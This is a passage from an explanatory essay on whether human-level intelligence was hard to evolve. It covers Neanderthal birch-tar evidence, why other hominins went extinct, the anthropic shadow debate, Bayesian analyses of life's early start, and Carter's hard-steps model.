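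Some of this evidence was first reported in 2025. Until then, researchers knew the Denisovans mainly from ancient DNA and a few scraps of bone and tooth. Qiaomei Fu and colleagues then recovered Denisovan DNA and proteins from a nearly complete skull, at least 146,000 years old, from Harbin in north-eastern China. Archaeologists working at Barnham in Suffolk also reported signs that people, probably early Neanderthals, were making fire there about 400,000 years ago. They had found heated ground and pieces of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint.

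*Homo naledi* does not fit an orderly progression from apes to humans. It lived in southern Africa at about the time *Homo sapiens* was emerging, with a brain not much larger than an australopith's. Lee Berger and colleagues argue that it carried its dead deep into a cave and buried them. Other specialists reply that the bones could have ended up there in other ways. If Berger's team is right, brain volume is a poor guide to what these species could do.

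### Estimating ability from skulls

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues tried to estimate the general intelligence of extinct primates from their skulls. For 68 living species other than humans, they used counts of how often researchers had reported five kinds of behaviour: tool use, extracting hidden food, innovation, social learning and deceiving others. They corrected the counts for the amount of research on each species and averaged them into one score for each species. Species with larger brains tended to score higher, so the team used that relationship to predict scores for 68 extinct species from brain volume. On this standardised scale, chimpanzees score 1.24, *Australopithecus afarensis* 1.27, *Homo erectus* 3.57, modern humans 5.08 and Neanderthals 5.31.

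The scores for extinct species and modern humans are brain volumes expressed on a different scale, because the team had to predict them from brain size. Gorillas have the largest brains of any living primate except humans, at about 490 cubic centimetres, so the estimate for *Homo erectus* extends the trend to twice that size. Even within the range of living apes' brain sizes, the predictions can be badly wrong. The extinct *Paranthropus robustus* had a brain almost exactly as large as a gorilla's and has a predicted score of 1.47, while the gorilla's score, based on its behaviour, is 0.02. *Homo floresiensis*, a tiny human relative from Indonesia, has a lower score than a chimpanzee, although archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains.

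The same study reported that ability evolved in bursts, with the largest rise after the split from the gorilla lineage about 10 million years ago. Because the fossil scores depend entirely on brain volume, they are evidence that brains grew in bursts, but not necessarily that ability did.

### What Neanderthals could do

Artefacts are more direct evidence of intelligence than skulls, and Neanderthals left plenty of them. Their abilities also bear on how hard intelligence is to evolve, because they contributed only a little to our ancestry. Our existence required the last common ancestor of the two lineages, which lived more than half a million years ago, but it did not require Neanderthals to become intelligent afterwards. If they did, then either that ancestor already had most of what intelligence requires, or the two lineages evolved the rest separately. In both cases, it is unlikely that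 human intelligence depended on an extremely improbable event in the last half million years.

Peeters and Zwart (2020), in *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*, trace how researchers went from seeing Neanderthals as primitive brutes to seeing them as basically human. They also criticise scholars' habit of looking for a new uniquely human trait whenever a supposedly unique one turns up in another species. The apparent gap therefore depends partly on which traits people choose to count. The archaeologist João Zilhão has long argued that Neanderthals were our cognitive equals. He, Dirk Hoffmann and other colleagues dated perforated seashells and pigments from a Spanish cave to about 115,000 years ago, long before modern humans settled in western Europe. Shells can acquire holes naturally, so the pigments are probably the stronger evidence.

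The most closely argued evidence is birch tar, a glue that has to be made by heating bark. *Identifying Palaeolithic birch tar production techniques* gives an age of at least 190,000 years for the oldest known tar, from Campitello in Italy, and attributes it to Neanderthals. Archaeologists long took such finds as evidence of planning because they believed tar could form only where oxygen was scarce, as it is underground. In 2019, Patrick Schmidt and colleagues showed that birch bark burning beside a stone leaves tar on the stone's surface, which someone lighting a fire could discover by accident.

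Researchers therefore had to establish how the tar was made before it could count as evidence of sophistication. Schmidt, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals*, made 61 batches of tar, using two techniques above ground and three below. They compared these with two lumps of tar from Königsaue in Germany, which are between 45,000 and 80,000 years old. Suberin, a polymer in birch bark, gave a clear signal in all the underground batches and a faint one, or none, in the others. Both lumps contained it. They also lacked the sooty compounds that the team found in a batch made above ground.

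Schmidt and colleagues concluded that Neanderthals had made the tar underground. Because nobody can watch or correct the process once the bark is buried, the team thinks that Neanderthals improved on a simpler method and passed the recipe on, a kind of accumulation that anthropologists call cumulative culture. The chemistry is good evidence for the underground method, but the inference to cumulative culture is less secure because it assumes that nobody could have discovered that method directly, and two lumps of tar cannot show a series of improvements. The team also could not completely rule out that Neanderthals had learned from *Homo sapiens*, although no early *Homo sapiens* site has yielded birch tar.

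Fajardo, Kozowyk and Langejans tried to measure how difficult tar making was. *Measuring ancient technological complexity and its cognitive implications using Petri nets* (2023) compared several methods using diagrams that break a process down into conditions and actions. They applied the same technique to larger-scale production in *Scaling Palaeolithic tar production processes exponentially increases behavioural complexity*, and found that using three stones instead of one made the simple method about 120 times more complex. They suggested that some such tasks were too much for a single Neanderthal.

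Schmidt and Tennie (2024), in *Problems with two recent Petri net analyses of Neanderthal adhesive technology*, object that the analyst decides what counts as a step. The diagrams treat "place rocks" as one step, but someone else might add flattening the ground first. Schmidt and Tennie also report that two beginners succeeded with the supposedly demanding method at the first attempt. That seems a serious problem for the complexity count, though the beginners were modern humans. In a separate exchange, Schmidt, Koch and Tennie (2023), in *Reply to Paul R.B. Kozowyk*, agree with their critic that birch tar can be evidence about ancient minds. The tar makes it likely that Neanderthals were capable planners and teachers, but it doesn't show how close they came to modern humans.

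### Why none of them survived

Suppose that 20 intermediate species each had an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving to the present. The probability that none of them did is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

so a completely empty gap would be a mild surprise. If each species had only a 2 per cent chance, the probability would be 0.67, and the gap would need no special explanation. It would also need none if the species' fates were linked, because a single cause could have removed many of them together. A complete clearing therefore suggests either very high background extinction or a shared cause, but a 12 per cent chance is not small enough to make the case strong.

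The most recent extinctions are harder to explain by ordinary extinction rates than the older ones. Mammal species typically last roughly a million years. With that average lifespan and a constant risk of extinction, a species would have only a 5 per cent chance of lasting three million years, so the absence of australopiths is unremarkable. But Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* were all alive 100,000 years ago. On the same assumptions, each had less than a 10 per cent chance of dying out since then, and the chance of losing all three independently is below 1 in 1,000. Even with an average lifespan of only 200,000 years, the chance of losing all three would be about 6 per cent.

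Large brains may have made the whole group more vulnerable to extinction. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik compared 536 species of placental mammal and found that those with larger brains have lower maximum rates of population growth, so they recover more slowly from disasters. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found that primates with higher estimated cognitive ability tended to persist for less time. This result may partly reflect how palaeoanthropologists classify fossils, since splitting the human lineage into many species makes each one look short-lived.

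The arrival of modern humans is the obvious candidate for a shared cause of these extinctions. Neanderthals had survived several ice ages but disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. The last signs of *Homo floresiensis* date from about 50,000 years ago, around the time modern humans reached the region.

Ajit Varki, a biologist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the real puzzle is why modern humans replaced their relatives so completely. In *Why are there no persisting hybrids of humans with Denisovans, Neanderthals*, he points out that when related populations can interbreed, biologists usually find several of them surviving side by side, with hybrid zones between them. He could find no other case in which one population from one place had replaced all the relatives it could interbreed with, everywhere they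 lived. He suggests that modern humans had a combination of many gene variants that gave them a cognitive advantage, and that hybrids inherited only part of this combination and so struggled to find mates in modern human groups.

As evidence, Varki cites mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. All ten sequences then available from other human populations fell outside the range found in people today. To Varki this suggests that the children of modern men and Neanderthal or Denisovan women did not grow up in modern human groups. But a few rare maternal lines could easily have disappeared by chance alone over 40,000 years. In 2017, Cosimo Posth and colleagues also argued that mitochondrial DNA had moved the other way, with late Neanderthals getting theirs from an African population related to modern humans. Varki accepts that the replacement could have happened by chance.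 His further proposal, that our ancestors crossed a psychological barrier involving awareness and denial of death, is much more speculative.

Modern humans also partly absorbed some of the lost populations by interbreeding with them. Most people outside Africa inherited roughly 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Liming Li, Joshua Akey and colleagues reported in 2024 that Neanderthals and modern humans had exchanged genes repeatedly over some 200,000 years, and they lowered the estimate of the Neanderthal breeding population to about 2,400. A population that small could have lost much of its separate identity by mixing with a larger one. It could also have died out even without modern humans. In simulations that Krist Vaesen and colleagues published in 2019, inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and random swings in births and deaths were together enough to cause extinction.

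Climate alone probably cannot explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. In 2020, Axel Timmermann simulated the spread of Neanderthals and modern humans during the climate changes of the period. In the simulation, abrupt cold spells eliminated the Neanderthals at the right time only if modern humans were also better at exploiting the environment. Varki cites a mathematical model by William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki that also predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition. Both models support competition as a sufficient cause, but neither can show what gave modern humans their advantage, which could have been better brains or larger groups with more accumulated knowledge.

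Modern humans cannot have caused the earlier extinctions. *Homo erectus* seems to have died out in Java before modern humans arrived there, and the last *Australopithecus* lived more than a million years before *Homo sapiens*. Shulman and Bostrom therefore go too far when they count all other hominids among the species that humans drove to extinction, though their argument about rivals depends only on the more recent extinctions.

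### Preemption

The first species to reach human-level intelligence may preempt its rivals, by exterminating them or by occupying the position of dominant tool-user, so our solitude need not mean that the step was hard. How much evidence it still provides depends on how reliable preemption is. Suppose that, without interference, some other lineage would have matched us by now with probability 0.9 if the step is easy and 0.001 if it is hard. Being alone then has a probability of 0.1 if the step is easy and 0.999 if it is hard, so our solitude favours the hard step by 10 to 1. Now let r be the probability that the first species blocks all the others. If the step is easy,

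P(alone) = r + (1 − r) × 0.1

With r = 0.5, this is 0.55, and the ratio in favour of a hard step falls from 10 to 1.8. With r = 0.9, the ratio falls to 1.1, so our being alone is almost no evidence for a hard step.

Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility that an intelligent species unable to manipulate objects might never develop the technology to preempt others, but they note that most of the clever animals they consider can use tools, with whales and dolphins as possible exceptions. The 0.9 in the example also favours the view that we should expect another species at our level. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years. If a new lineage reached our level once every 10 million years on average, the chance of another arriving in that time would be about 3 per cent, and we should expect to be alone even without preemption.

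Another lineage could also have preempted us. If one had reached human-level intelligence 20 million years ago, our ancestors might never have had the chance to do so. We may therefore be able to observe only a past without earlier civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom say that estimating how often intelligence evolves requires the same correction as estimating the frequency of disasters that would have killed us.

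### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed that correction for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and similar catastrophes. A catastrophe severe enough to wipe out our ancestors cannot appear in our past, and the authors call this hidden region of possible histories the anthropic shadow. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance that our ancestors would survive it. Then

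P(catastrophe, given that we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Such catastrophes would then occur 5.5 times as often as survivors would find them in their own past. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot use the historical record to reassure ourselves about an event that would certainly have killed everyone. For rivals, P would be the chance that another lineage evolved human-level intelligence first, and Q the chance that our ancestors would have evolved it anyway.

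The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the correction is a mistake. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but points out that long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. Suppose that geologists find k eruptions in n periods, and that life had a known chance q of surviving each one. If the true rate is p per period, the probability of that record, including our survival, is

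(a constant) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

The last factor does not contain p, so it does not affect which value of p fits best. The best estimate is k/n, the observed frequency, as it would be for coin tosses.

Using the numbers above, suppose there was one eruption in 11 periods and q = 0.1. If we treat survival as given, this record is about four times as probable with a true rate of 1/2 as with a true rate of 1/11, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as probable at the lower rate. Together, these facts favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

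Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet is safe, studying the Earth's record. Jill would have existed whatever happened here, so no part of the Earth's history is hidden from her, and she should accept the observed frequency without correcting it. An Earthling who has the same information should agree with her. Jill has the same role as the star-dwelling beings in Neal's argument about intelligence. A post titled *Against Anthropic Shadow* had also argued against the correction, though its author was extremely uncertain.

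The disagreement can greatly change an estimate. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed to estimate the natural risk of human extinction. On a simple calculation, humans were about a million times more likely to survive that long if the annual risk was 1 in 100 million than if it was 7 in 100,000. The three researchers then considered models in which a species must survive for a long time before it can study its own past. In the extreme case where this takes the whole 200,000 years, the evidence no longer favours either figure. Thomas replies that these models take for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, when that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low.

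Someone who accepts Carter's reasoning about our existence need not accept Thomas's argument. If the rate is the same on all Earth-like planets and there are enough of them, some will have survivors at either rate, and every survivor will find a record of survival. That record then no longer favors the lower rate by a factor of 280, and the anthropic shadow returns. Under SIA, the lower rate is again favored by that factor because it leaves about 280 times as many surviving planets. Thomas notes the connection with SIA but holds that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on philosophers agreeing about what our existence shows.

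A rival species that preempted our ancestors would itself have been an observer, whereas an eruption that killed them might have left nobody to study it. If intelligence evolved quickly and easily, most observers would probably belong to species that appeared early in their planet's history. Our late arrival could therefore be evidence against this, even if the absence of earlier rivals is not.

### Smooth generations and fast change

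Extinction explains the gap between living species, but it does not show that the change was slow. Dawkins's line of mothers and daughters would look smooth at almost any speed of change. If brains grew from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over 3 million years, at 25 years per generation, the average increase was less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. If the same growth had taken only 25,000 years, the average increase would have been 0.9 cubic centimetres per generation, still far too little to notice among people whose brains differ by hundreds. Someone walking along the line would need to know when each mother lived to tell the two histories apart.

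Dated fossils rule out a fast increase in brain size from apes to humans, since *Homo erectus*, with a brain of intermediate size, existed for well over a million years. Fossils don't show how quickly mental ability changed, because Neanderthals had brains as large as ours but archaeologists still disagree about their abilities. Dated artefacts can help to answer that, but stone tools survive far better than wood or fibre, and speech leaves no direct trace.

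## How much one origin can tell us about a rate

We know of one case in which human-level intelligence evolved. To see how much a single case can tell us, imagine running the Earth's history many times and counting how many lineages independently reach human-level intelligence in each run. Let m be the average count. If the origins are independent and happen at a constant rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of exactly n origins is

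P(n) = e^(−m) × m^n / n!

In our own history, n is 1. If someone had picked that history blindly from all the runs, we could set limits on m in both directions. A value is too low if it gives less than a 5 per cent chance of any origin at all, and too high if it gives less than a 5 per cent chance of one origin or none:

1 − e^(−m) = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.051

e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, so m ≈ 4.74

Particle physicists set limits in the same way when they have seen a single event, and the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2014) lists both numbers in a table. The upper limit is almost 100 times the lower, so even an unbiased sample of one leaves the rate very uncertain. Baak and Snoek applied the same lower limit to the observable universe as a whole.

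But nobody picked our history blindly. The runs with no origin have nobody in them to do the counting, so we need the probability of exactly one origin given that there was at least one:

P(1, given at least one) = m / (e^m − 1)

When m is tiny, this probability is almost exactly 1, so the lower limit on m disappears. The upper limit hardly changes, because we would still be unlikely to be alone if m were high. The probability falls to 0.05 when m is about 4.5. Below that, our being alone is weak evidence for a low rate. It favours a vanishingly small m over an m of 1 by 1.7 to 1, and over an m of 3 by about 6 to 1.

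If the first species to reach our level always preempts the others, the upper limit disappears too, because every history with observers then has exactly one origin, whatever m is. The only evidence left in that case is the date at which intelligence arose. Even without preemption, the upper limit should be higher than 4.5, because that figure assumes a complete history, and later lineages have had little time to appear since humans did.

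### Inferring a rate from a date

Researchers have mostly worked out how to learn from a date by studying the origin of life. Suppose that an event happens at a constant rate of λ per billion years, so that the average wait is 1/λ. The probability density for its first happening at time t is

λ e^(−λt)

We could only ever observe a date that falls within some period T, such as the time between the Earth becoming habitable and the present. To allow for that, we divide by the probability that the event happens within T at all:

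λ e^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

This correction, called truncation, matters most when the rate is slow. If the average wait is much longer than T, the expression is very close to 1/T, so the event is almost equally likely to happen at any time in the period. The event never happens on most planets, but on the few where it does, it happens in the first tenth of the period about as often as in the last tenth. Average waits of 100 billion years and 10^1000 years therefore give practically the same distribution of dates, and we can't use the date of the event to distinguish between them.

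Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, applied this formula to life, with a T of 4.3 billion years and a t of 250 million years. The best-fitting average wait is also about 250 million years, but it makes the observed date only about six times as probable as an endlessly long average wait does. Brewer wrote that if life is extraordinarily rare, we would have to be "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so" to see it start so early.

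### A confident answer from an unnoticed assumption

A few years earlier, Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...*, had reached a much more confident answer from nearly the same model. They imagined gamblers who each buy one lottery ticket a day and all have the same unknown chance q of winning. Someone picks a gambler at random from those who won within N days, and it turns out that she had already won within n days. The probability of that is

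(1 − (1 − q)^n) / (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The gamblers stand for planets, and a day for the longest time that life could have taken to appear on Earth, which Lineweaver and Davis put at about 600 million years. Earth is therefore a gambler who won on the first day. For their main result they set N to 2, which allows life to have taken up to twice as long. They concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that life arises on more than 13 per cent of Earth-like planets older than about a billion years.

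With these numbers, the formula simplifies to 1/(2 − q). This is 1/2 when q is close to zero and 1 when q is 1, so the early date can never favour common life over extremely rare life by more than 2 to 1. Almost all the confidence came from the prior. Lineweaver and Davis treated every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally probable. This seemingly neutral prior gives a chance of only one in a million that q is below one in a million. Before any evidence is considered, it implies with 95 per cent confidence that life arises on more than 9.75 per cent of the planets. The evidence raised that figure to 13 per cent.

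Brewer pointed out that the uniform prior makes a q between 0.49 and 0.51 just as plausible as a q between 0 and 0.02. Someone ignorant of the chemistry doesn't even know the order of magnitude, and a log-uniform prior expresses that better. But this prior on the average wait gives no 95 per cent limit, because the likelihood levels off instead of falling to zero as the wait gets longer. The answer therefore depends on the maximum wait one allows, and nobody knows what that should be.

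In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) reached the same conclusion and compared several priors. They also accounted for the time evolution needs to produce observers, since life that began too late would not have led to us by now. In their optimistic scenario, life appeared within 200 million years, out of a possible 3 billion. A very fast process would almost certainly produce life that early, while a very slow one would have a 0.2/3 chance, so the likelihood ratio is 15. In their conservative scenarios, life took up to 800 million years out of a possible 900 million, and the ratio is only 1.1.

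Even in the optimistic scenario, the prior mattered more than the date. Life almost certainly begins easily if all rates up to some maximum start out equally probable, but almost certainly doesn't if all average waits do. The evidence hardly changed either starting belief. The date had some influence under a log-uniform prior. With rates between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years, Spiegel and Turner found a 12 per cent chance that the rate was below one per billion years. If we extend that prior down to 10^−22, which corresponds to life arising about once in the observable universe, the same formula gives roughly 40 per cent.

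### Kipping's odds for rapid life

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long evolution takes to get from the first life to observers. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping instead treated the rate of this step as a second unknown, alongside the rate at which life starts. He modeled both steps within a single habitable window of 5.3 billion years, from when the Earth had oceans, about 4.4 billion years ago, to when plants will die out, about 0.9 billion years from now.

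On Kipping's figures, the shared window had only 0.9 billion years to spare, so a billion-year delay in the origin of life would have left too little time for us to evolve. Lineweaver and Davis had argued that our existence did not require life to begin quickly, because if it had begun a billion years later, we would have evolved a billion years later, on an older Earth.

His main result is a formula. If t is the time between the Earth becoming habitable and the earliest evidence of life, the likelihood ratio between fast and slow life is at least

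T / (2t)

when t is small enough. The 2 comes from the selection effect. If life and intelligence are both slow, all the pairs of waits that fit into the window are equally likely. Pairs with an early start for life leave more room for the second wait, so early starts are over-represented, and the chance that life appears within time t is about 2t/T instead of t/T. If life is fast, that chance is close to 1. Kipping calls the ratio a minimum because it assumes that intelligence is slow, and the case for fast life only gets stronger if intelligence is faster.

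In 2020 the ratio was 2.8 using undisputed microfossils from about 3.5 billion years ago, and 8.7 using disputed evidence from 4.1 billion years ago. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) updated the calculation with the new date for the last universal common ancestor.

| Evidence of early life | Date (billion years ago) | t (billion years) | Odds for fast life |
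|---|---|---|---|
| Layered microbial structures in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon inside a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 0.3 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.2 | 13 to 1 |

The paper's abstract gives these odds as 3:1, 9:1 and 13:1. Statisticians conventionally call a ratio above 10 strong evidence. Kipping found that the ratio stayed above 10 whatever he assumed about the remaining life of the biosphere. It was still 10 if an unknown civilisation had existed in the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago. But his 68 per cent range for the ratio runs from 9.9 to 18.4, and he says the result depends on the new date, which comes from a molecular clock and may be wrong.

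Two of the model's assumptions seem more important than the exact date. One is that life could have started at any time in the window. Spiegel and Turner considered the possibility that only a young planet has the right conditions. Lineweaver and Davis suggested that heat from large impacts might have helped life to begin, in which case it had to begin during the bombardment. If the right conditions lasted only 500 million years, a start within the first 200 million is not very surprising, and the ratio falls to about 2.5.

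The other assumption is that getting from the first life to observers was a single slow process. Flambaum (2002), in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth..."*, had already objected that we should expect an early start if about ten crucial steps came afterwards. If all ten were slow, the ratio falls from 13 to about 3, so Kipping's figure is a minimum only within his two-stage model.

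### Where the disagreement lies

In 2026, Brewer returned to the question with Lewis and Goodman and applied Full Indexical Conditioning, their rule for reasoning from one's own existence. For life that began at time t, the rule gives a likelihood proportional to

(1 − e^(−NλT)) × λ e^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

where N is the number of habitable planets. Everything after the multiplication sign is the truncated formula again. The bracket in front of it is the probability that life arises anywhere, which is almost exactly 1 unless life is so rare that we should expect it on none of the N planets. Brewer and colleagues used a start after 0.5 billion years. In a window of 10 billion years, the best-fitting rate then makes the date about seven times as probable as a very slow rate does. As the rate slows further, the likelihood stays level until life becomes improbable everywhere. They conclude that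 the early date does not rule out pessimistic rates.

The two likelihoods are nearly the same, although this result seems to contradict Kipping's. Brewer and colleagues show that Brewer's 2008 formula and a simplified version of Kipping's differ only in that Brewer took for granted that life had begun by now, while Kipping also counted that fact as evidence. In all these calculations, the likelihood of very slow rates is lower than the maximum by a factor of roughly ten, which varies with the date and the window. Kipping's 13 to 1 is one such ratio.

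So the disagreement is mostly about the prior. Kipping's ratio equals the odds for fast life only if fast and slow life were equally probable beforehand. Someone who initially thought slow life 100 times more probable should still favour it by about 8 to 1. Kipping also proposes an "objective" prior for the fraction of Earth-like histories in which life arises. His ratio between the extremes does not depend on this prior, which favours fractions close to 0 or 1 over those in the middle but gives only a 2 per cent probability to fractions below 1 in 1,000, and 0.06 per cent to fractions below 1 in a million. A log-uniform prior that reaches down to one origin in the observable universe puts more than half of its probability below 1 in a million. Since nobody knows how chemistry becomes life, it's hard to see how either prior could be considered the neutral one.

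Only people who count our existence as evidence dispute the likelihood itself. Under Neal's Full Non-Indexical Conditioning, the truncation disappears and the likelihood becomes proportional to λ e^(−λt). This falls towards zero as the rate does, so very slow rates are practically excluded. Whitmire also counts our existence as evidence that life arises easily, but agrees that the early date alone cannot show that life begins quickly, because our evolution needed so much time afterwards.

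### Why the late arrival of intelligence says less

The same method works for intelligence, but the date is much less informative because human-level intelligence appeared late, about 4.4 billion years into a window of 5.3 billion. We can date it to either the first *Homo sapiens* or the first radio transmitter, since a few million years hardly matter on this scale. If we treat the whole path from the first oceans to humans as a single random wait, the truncated formula gives the following figures.

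| Average wait (billion years) | Chance of intelligence within the window | Odds against this wait, compared with an extremely long one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 630 to 1 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 15 to 1 |
| 2 | 93% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 65% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 50 | 10% | 1.04 to 1 |

The date is strong evidence against very short waits, because a process that usually takes half a billion years should have produced intelligence much earlier. It is weak evidence about whether intelligence is common or rare. An average wait of 2 billion years would produce intelligence on 93 per cent of Earth-like planets, yet the date favours Hard Intelligence over it by only about 3 to 1. The date barely helps to distinguish an average wait of 50 billion years from an endless one.

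Kipping reached a similar conclusion with a fuller calculation. He found that the late date rules out a rapid evolution of intelligence, but not the possibility that intelligence is extremely rare and the Earth was lucky. He gives odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if the Earth's history were rerun. These odds compare slow evolution with an average over all possible rates, so they depend somewhat on the prior, though two different priors gave similar results. Spiegel and Turner had suggested in a footnote that the late arrival of radio technology might be a weak sign that such technology is rare, and Brewer and colleagues also call the evidence weak.

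An early date is more useful than a late one for separating common from rare, because slow processes seldom produce one. If life usually takes a long time to start, the chance of its appearing in the first 4 per cent of the window is only about 4 per cent, or 8 per cent after Kipping's correction, and a fast process would explain the date much better. A late date is unsurprising for a slow process and only mildly surprising for one that usually takes a couple of billion years. The earliest trace of life shows only that life had begun by then, so even an extremely rapid start fits the evidence. We know almost exactly when intelligence appeared, so the evidence counts strongly against the shortest waits.

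### What a second case would add

A second, independent origin of life would tell us far more than a better date for the first one. We had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but we did not have to find life on Mars as well. Spiegel and Turner worked through this example. If Mars had the same rate as the Earth and life had 500 million years to begin there, the evidence gains an extra factor of

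1 − e^(−0.5λ)

This factor doesn't need to be divided by anything to account for our existence, because we could have existed without life on Mars. When λ is small, the factor is close to λ/2, so it shrinks in proportion to the rate and the likelihood no longer levels off at low rates. At a rate of 0.001 per billion years, the chance of finding Martian life would be about 1 in 2,000, while at a fast rate it would be close to 1. Such a discovery would be far stronger evidence against the slowest rates than any date for the origin of life on Earth.

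Astrobiologists would have to show that the second origin was independent, since meteorites could have carried microbes between Mars and the Earth. Such a transfer would be a less likely explanation for life on a planet around another star, or for a second form of life on Earth that was unrelated to everything else alive. A planet with a different chemistry would be a less direct test, because life might begin there at a different rate. Spiegel and Turner point out that if rates vary, observers will tend to live on planets where life begins unusually easily, so life's early start on Earth will make it seem to begin more easily than it does on average.

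Searches that find nothing are informative too. Suppose astronomers could reliably check 100 Earth-like planets, chosen without regard to whether they had life, and found no life. The Particle Data Group gives 3.00 as the 95 per cent upper limit on a Poisson average when no events are observed, so the upper limit on the share of such planets where life arises would be about 3 per cent. Brewer mentions that a theory of the origin of life could help without a second planet, if it were good enough to calculate the average wait for life from chemistry.

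None of these discoveries would directly show how often life produces human-level intelligence. For intelligence, the equivalent of finding Martian microbes would be detecting a signal from another civilisation or finding traces of an earlier one on Earth. Kipping assumes that no earlier civilisation existed here and says he would redo his calculations if someone found one.

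## Hard steps and the late date of human intelligence

Human-level intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable window. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, took this late date as a clue to how unlikely our evolution was. When he wrote, astronomers expected the Sun to burn steadily for about 10 billion years, and evolution had taken roughly 4 billion years to produce a civilisation. The two periods are surprisingly close for unrelated processes. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak.

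Carter compared the window with the average time evolution would need to produce intelligence on a planet that stayed habitable for ever. There are three possibilities:

- The average is much shorter than the window. Intelligence should then have appeared early in the Earth's history, and it didn't.
- The average is about as long as the window. The date would then be unremarkable, but two unrelated periods would have to match by chance.
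- The average is much longer than the window. Intelligence would then fail to appear on almost every planet. Where it did appear, it would usually take up a good part of the window, because finishing in a small fraction of it would be rarer still.

Carter compared the average time intelligent life takes to evolve with the lifetime of the Sun. He rejected a much shorter average because humans would then probably have evolved earlier, and he thought it an implausible coincidence for the two times to be about equal. He concluded that evolution would typically need far longer than the Sun allows, so civilisations like ours are probably very rare.

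In the single-wait model, the date favours an infinite average wait over one of 5 billion years by only 1.5 to 1, so the case against a matching average comes almost entirely from the prior. Suppose the average is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from 10^6 to 10^16 years, and the date rules out everything below about 3 billion. Roughly 85 per cent of the remaining probability then lies above 30 billion years, as Carter would expect. But if the range stops at 10^11 years, only about a third of it does.

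Carter's conclusion also depends on not counting our existence as evidence. Whitmire counts it, and so reaches the opposite conclusion about the origin of life.

### How hard steps divide up the time

Carter estimated that, with a breeding advantage of about 1 per cent, natural selection could produce major changes in a few thousand generations. Human evolution took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if selection had always strongly favoured changes leading to us. He therefore thought that most of that time passed between necessary developments, until circumstances happened to favour the next one. Some developments, such as eyes, would evolve soon enough on almost any habitable planet. A hard step is a necessary development whose average waiting time is longer than the time the planet remains habitable.

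To see what hard steps do to the dates, let T be the length of the window and n the number of hard steps, which must happen in order. Once a step becomes possible, it happens at a constant rate λ, so a wait of t again has the probability density λ e^(−λt). For a step much slower than the window, the exponential stays close to 1 throughout, and the density is just λ. The density for a whole sequence of waits is then

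λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ

Every way of fitting the n waits into the window of length T is equally probable, as if someone had dropped n points at random on a line of length T and numbered them from left to right.

Each point has a t/T chance of landing before t. Among planets where all the steps happen within the window, the chance that they have finished by time t is therefore

P(finished by t) = (t/T)^n

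The n points also cut the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length. One of these pieces is the time left over after the last step, so on average

time between steps = time left over = T/(n + 1)

Neither result depends on the rates. If one hard step becomes a million times slower, successful planets become a million times rarer, but the steps on those planets still occur at the same dates.

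Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrates this with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and the averages for those successes look like this:

| Lock | Average time with no deadline | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
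| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

Someone who heard only about the successes could identify the two easy locks but would struggle to rank the other three by difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock that takes a million years to open on average would take about a quarter of an hour in successful attempts, because attempts in which it took much longer would have failed. Similarly, we can't use the dates of the hard steps in our past to work out how hard each one was.

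### How many hard steps fit the date

The time left after intelligence evolved is evidence about the number of hard steps. If the window is 5.5 billion years long and 1.1 billion remain, the expected time left, T/(n + 1), matches the actual time left when n is 4. Larger values of n fit less well, because intelligence would usually arrive closer to the end of the window.

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Successful planets that finish with at least 1.1 billion years left |
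|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
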